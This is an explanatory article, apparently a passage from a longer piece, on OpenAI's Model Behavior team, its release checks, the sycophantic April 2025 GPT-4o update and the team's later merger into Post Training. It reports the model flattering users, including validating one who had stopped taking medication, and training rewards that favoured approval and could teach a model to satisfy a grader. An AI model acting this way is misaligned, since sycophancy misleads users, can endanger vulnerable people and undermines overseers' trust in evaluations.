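On 13 February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature with a small share of ChatGPT users, and Jang presented it publicly. The feature let ChatGPT carry facts from one conversation into another. Users could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, tell it to forget something or switch the feature off.

Those controls are ordinary product work, but someone also had to decide what the model should remember without being asked. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as a user's health, unless the user explicitly requested it. This is a default like those in the Model Spec, and it involves privacy and training as well as product design. Jang's part in the announcement supports the reports that she worked on memory, though it doesn't show whether she chose that default. She was still presenting product features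 within months of starting the Model Spec, so her product and behavior jobs probably overlapped for some time.

### The departures of 2024

Several of Jang's senior partners left within about six months of the first Model Spec's publication. Schulman, the Spec's co-founder, left for the rival AI company Anthropic in August 2024. Barret Zoph, who had led post-training with him, left in September. Weng, a senior safety researcher who had worked on refusals since GPT-4, left in November. No public source describes how these departures affected the access Jang's team had to training. Wolfe stayed and kept working on the Spec.

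## How much say did the team have over releases, and why was it merged into Post Training?

In spring 2025 Model Behavior could object to a new version of ChatGPT, but nothing on the public record suggests it could block its release. The best evidence is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released despite the team's doubts and began withdrawing three days later.

### The checks before a release

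By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, researchers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. That model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Advisory |
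| Vibe check | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Could block |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Advisory, but decisive in April 2025 |

When it described this process on 2 May 2025, OpenAI called only the safety evaluations "blocking". None of them tested whether a model did harm by agreeing with people too readily. The company also measured hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but mostly to track progress from one model to the next. It tested only its most advanced models for further risks, such as whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It admitted that its review of general behavior was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the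 safety risks it already tracked.

Model Behavior ran the vibe check, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

### The April 2025 update

Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year and oversaw the update, had introduced audience measurement in early 2023. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned was an important measure of success, and it mattered a great deal to the product team.

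The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off. One member told the Times that HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' subjective impressions, despite good evaluations and A/B test results. It chose to release the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on 25 April, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

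Users began complaining almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law recounts a more alarming case, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

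That version, known inside the company as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Fortune reported Altman's complaint on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that he was including GG. They write that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This decision may be better evidence of how much weight the company gave to behavior than the original release. On 25 April the managers could dismiss the testers' concerns as too picky. A few days later everyone knew about the problem, and OpenAI still accepted a milder case of it to keep the better performance, though it adjusted the system prompt.

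### How the new reward encouraged flattery

The update combined several changes, including improvements to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

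An example with invented numbers shows how researchers who tested each change separately could miss this. Suppose the existing training scores a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.08 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 0.12 higher, so the change looks harmless, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher and training starts to reinforce flattery. The real changes were less uniform. For example, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

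Jang gave a similar explanation in her Reddit session, saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. After the withdrawal, staff examined what had gone into HH and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of both the model's training and the test. A model that had learned to win quick approval would do well. None of the offline evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's habit of imitating the user, but had not made this research part of the release process. Of the four checks, only the vibe check picked up the problem, and it was the only one whose result was an impression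 rather than a set of numbers.

### Did the testers warn about sycophancy?

OpenAI and the Times agree that testers had doubts about HH before the release, but they differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that some said the model "felt" slightly off. The Times, citing three employees, reported that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

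OpenAI was better placed to know because it had the testers' reports, the Slack messages and the people who made the decision. It also had a reason to choose its words carefully, since ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a precise one. In its first statement, earlier that week, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and had not mentioned the testers' doubts.

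The journalists interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The existence of the channel is fairly well established, since it has three sources. The evidence for the team's verdict on HH is weaker, because the journalists attribute it to one member of the team. Their article came out about seven months after the release, and people who had vague doubts about a notorious failure may later remember them as sharp ones. The article places the channel before the decision to release, but doesn't date it or quote any of its messages.

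Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's denial covers only what testers flagged during hands-on testing, and the same sentence acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel could have been part of that discussion. A complaint about gushing language is also easy to mistake for one about tone. Most likely, the team recognised the problem and discussed it as sycophancy, while the people deciding on the release heard something closer to a complaint about style. If testers did report sycophancy by name in their results, OpenAI's denial is wrong, but only the test reports could show whether they did.

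It is also unclear who made the final decision. Georgetown Law listed this as an open question in July 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that Turley oversaw the update, but did not say who approved the release or what Jang advised.

### The promise to block releases over behavior

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to approve model behavior explicitly before every launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, based on rough measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This was almost exactly the situation in April. If the rule had been in force and OpenAI had followed it, Model Behavior's objection could have been enough to stop HH.

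Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had carried out its fixes, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged an independent check.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model, provided better evidence on 7 August. Researchers had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had therefore added a measure of sycophancy to both of the checks that had missed it in April. The results are less convincing because the company did not say how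 much the scoring in the tests differed from the scoring in training, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader.

OpenAI continued to measure sycophancy. When users found GPT-5 cold, the company made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a post that a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added emotional reliance to the company's published safety evaluations. Emotional reliance was one of the subjects OpenAI had been researching in April without using the results to decide on releases.

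These documents are evidence of testing, but none describes a release that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of the model's behavior, or gives a score that would have stopped GPT-5. A company has little reason to publicize a release it held back, so the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise.

A minor case from 2026 suggests that hands-on testing still didn't always keep faults from reaching users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that employees trying GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding product, noticed at once that the model mentioned goblins unusually often. Its training had started before researchers found the cause, and goblins appeared more often in live use than they had with GPT-5.4. This is a weak test of the promise, since few people would cancel a launch over such a minor fault.

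### The August 2025 merger

In a memo that August, Mark Chen put Model Behavior under Max Schwarzer, the leader of Post Training. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes, according to TechBriefly. Chen said personality had become a critical factor in developing the models, so the people working on it should be closer to core model development.

TechBriefly's summary of the memo does not connect the merger with the April update. At the time, GPT-5 had just come out, users were objecting to its manner, and OpenAI had restored access to GPT-4o in response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued the company the same month. Any of this could also have made personality seem more urgent to Chen, but no source says that it prompted the decision.

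When her team moved to Post Training, Jang instead became general manager of OAI Labs, a new research group inside OpenAI set up to invent and prototype ways for people to work with AI. She reported directly to Chen. She told TechCrunch that she wanted to go beyond chat, which she associated with companionship, and agents, which emphasized autonomy. She thought of AI systems as "instruments for thinking, making, playing, doing, learning, and connecting". In her announcement on X, she presented the move as a chance to start something new, but it is unknown whether she chose to leave the team or Chen's plan left no place for her.

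Jang was still running OAI Labs on 2 March 2026, when *OpenAI Hires ‘Jester’ Who Hacked Silicon Valley for Fun* (Jungco, 2026) reported a new hire there. By July she had left the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, which lists her and Schwarzer among that year's departures but gives no dates or reasons.

### Closeness to training or a separate voice

Chen's argument fits what went wrong in April. Researchers created the problem when they chose and weighted the reward signals. By the time Model Behavior did its vibe check, the company could only accept or reject a finished model, and rejecting it meant giving up other teams' improvements. Somebody inside Post Training could have questioned the thumbs signal while it was still easy to change. OpenAI also noted in the GPT-5 document that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training,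 which is another reason to put people who care about personality near the training.

The drawback is that a team reporting to the head of Post Training has to object to its own manager's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported a similar dispute in 2026, when Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive. Chen argued that safety staff would shape decisions earlier, and critics replied that the staff would have less independence and less power to delay a product.

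Model Behavior had less to lose from the merger than a safety team would have, because it had no veto. Its independence allowed it to disagree with the people who had built HH, but the disagreement changed nothing. On that record, the merger probably gave its members more influence over how models turned out, while making them somewhat less able to criticise a finished one. How much less depends a good deal on who gives the approval that OpenAI promised in May 2025. The company would still have an independent check on behavior if that person worked outside Post Training, but not if the head of Post Training were responsible for both building the model and judging its manner. OpenAI did not say in its promise who would decide.

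### Where the work sat in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was advertising jobs working on personality in several parts of post-training. The most detailed advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, was for a group that trains agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools and computers. In it the company defined personality as "much more than writing style or general likability" and said an agent should understand what the user is trying to achieve, ask useful questions, handle disagreement honestly and know when to act without being told.

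The older Model Behavior advertisement, from June 2025, centred on evals, with the researcher working alongside the groups that did the training. The new job includes evals too, but the researcher also produces training data, improves reward models and follows a project from the first sign of a fault through to launch. The researcher would also help choose the data for pretraining, the initial training on text, and update old training data as OpenAI's idea of good behavior changed. OpenAI said in the older advertisement that the team would "take responsibility for how OpenAI's models behave". The new one contains no claim that broad, and it doesn't mention writing rules about refusals.

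One of the new duties is to study users' signals to learn which behaviors produce trust, satisfaction, "continued use" and successful outcomes. HH, the April 2025 update, had done very well on continued use. The advertisement also mentions trust and honest disagreement, which may limit the emphasis on continued use, but OpenAI doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

Two other groups had overlapping duties. The Model Experience team shaped ChatGPT's "default character and behavior", according to OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience*. This team was probably the closest match to Jang's old remit. The Personality & Model Behavior team worked on tailoring ChatGPT to individual users, and OpenAI had been recruiting for it since before the merger. OpenAI has not said which of these groups took in her former staff.
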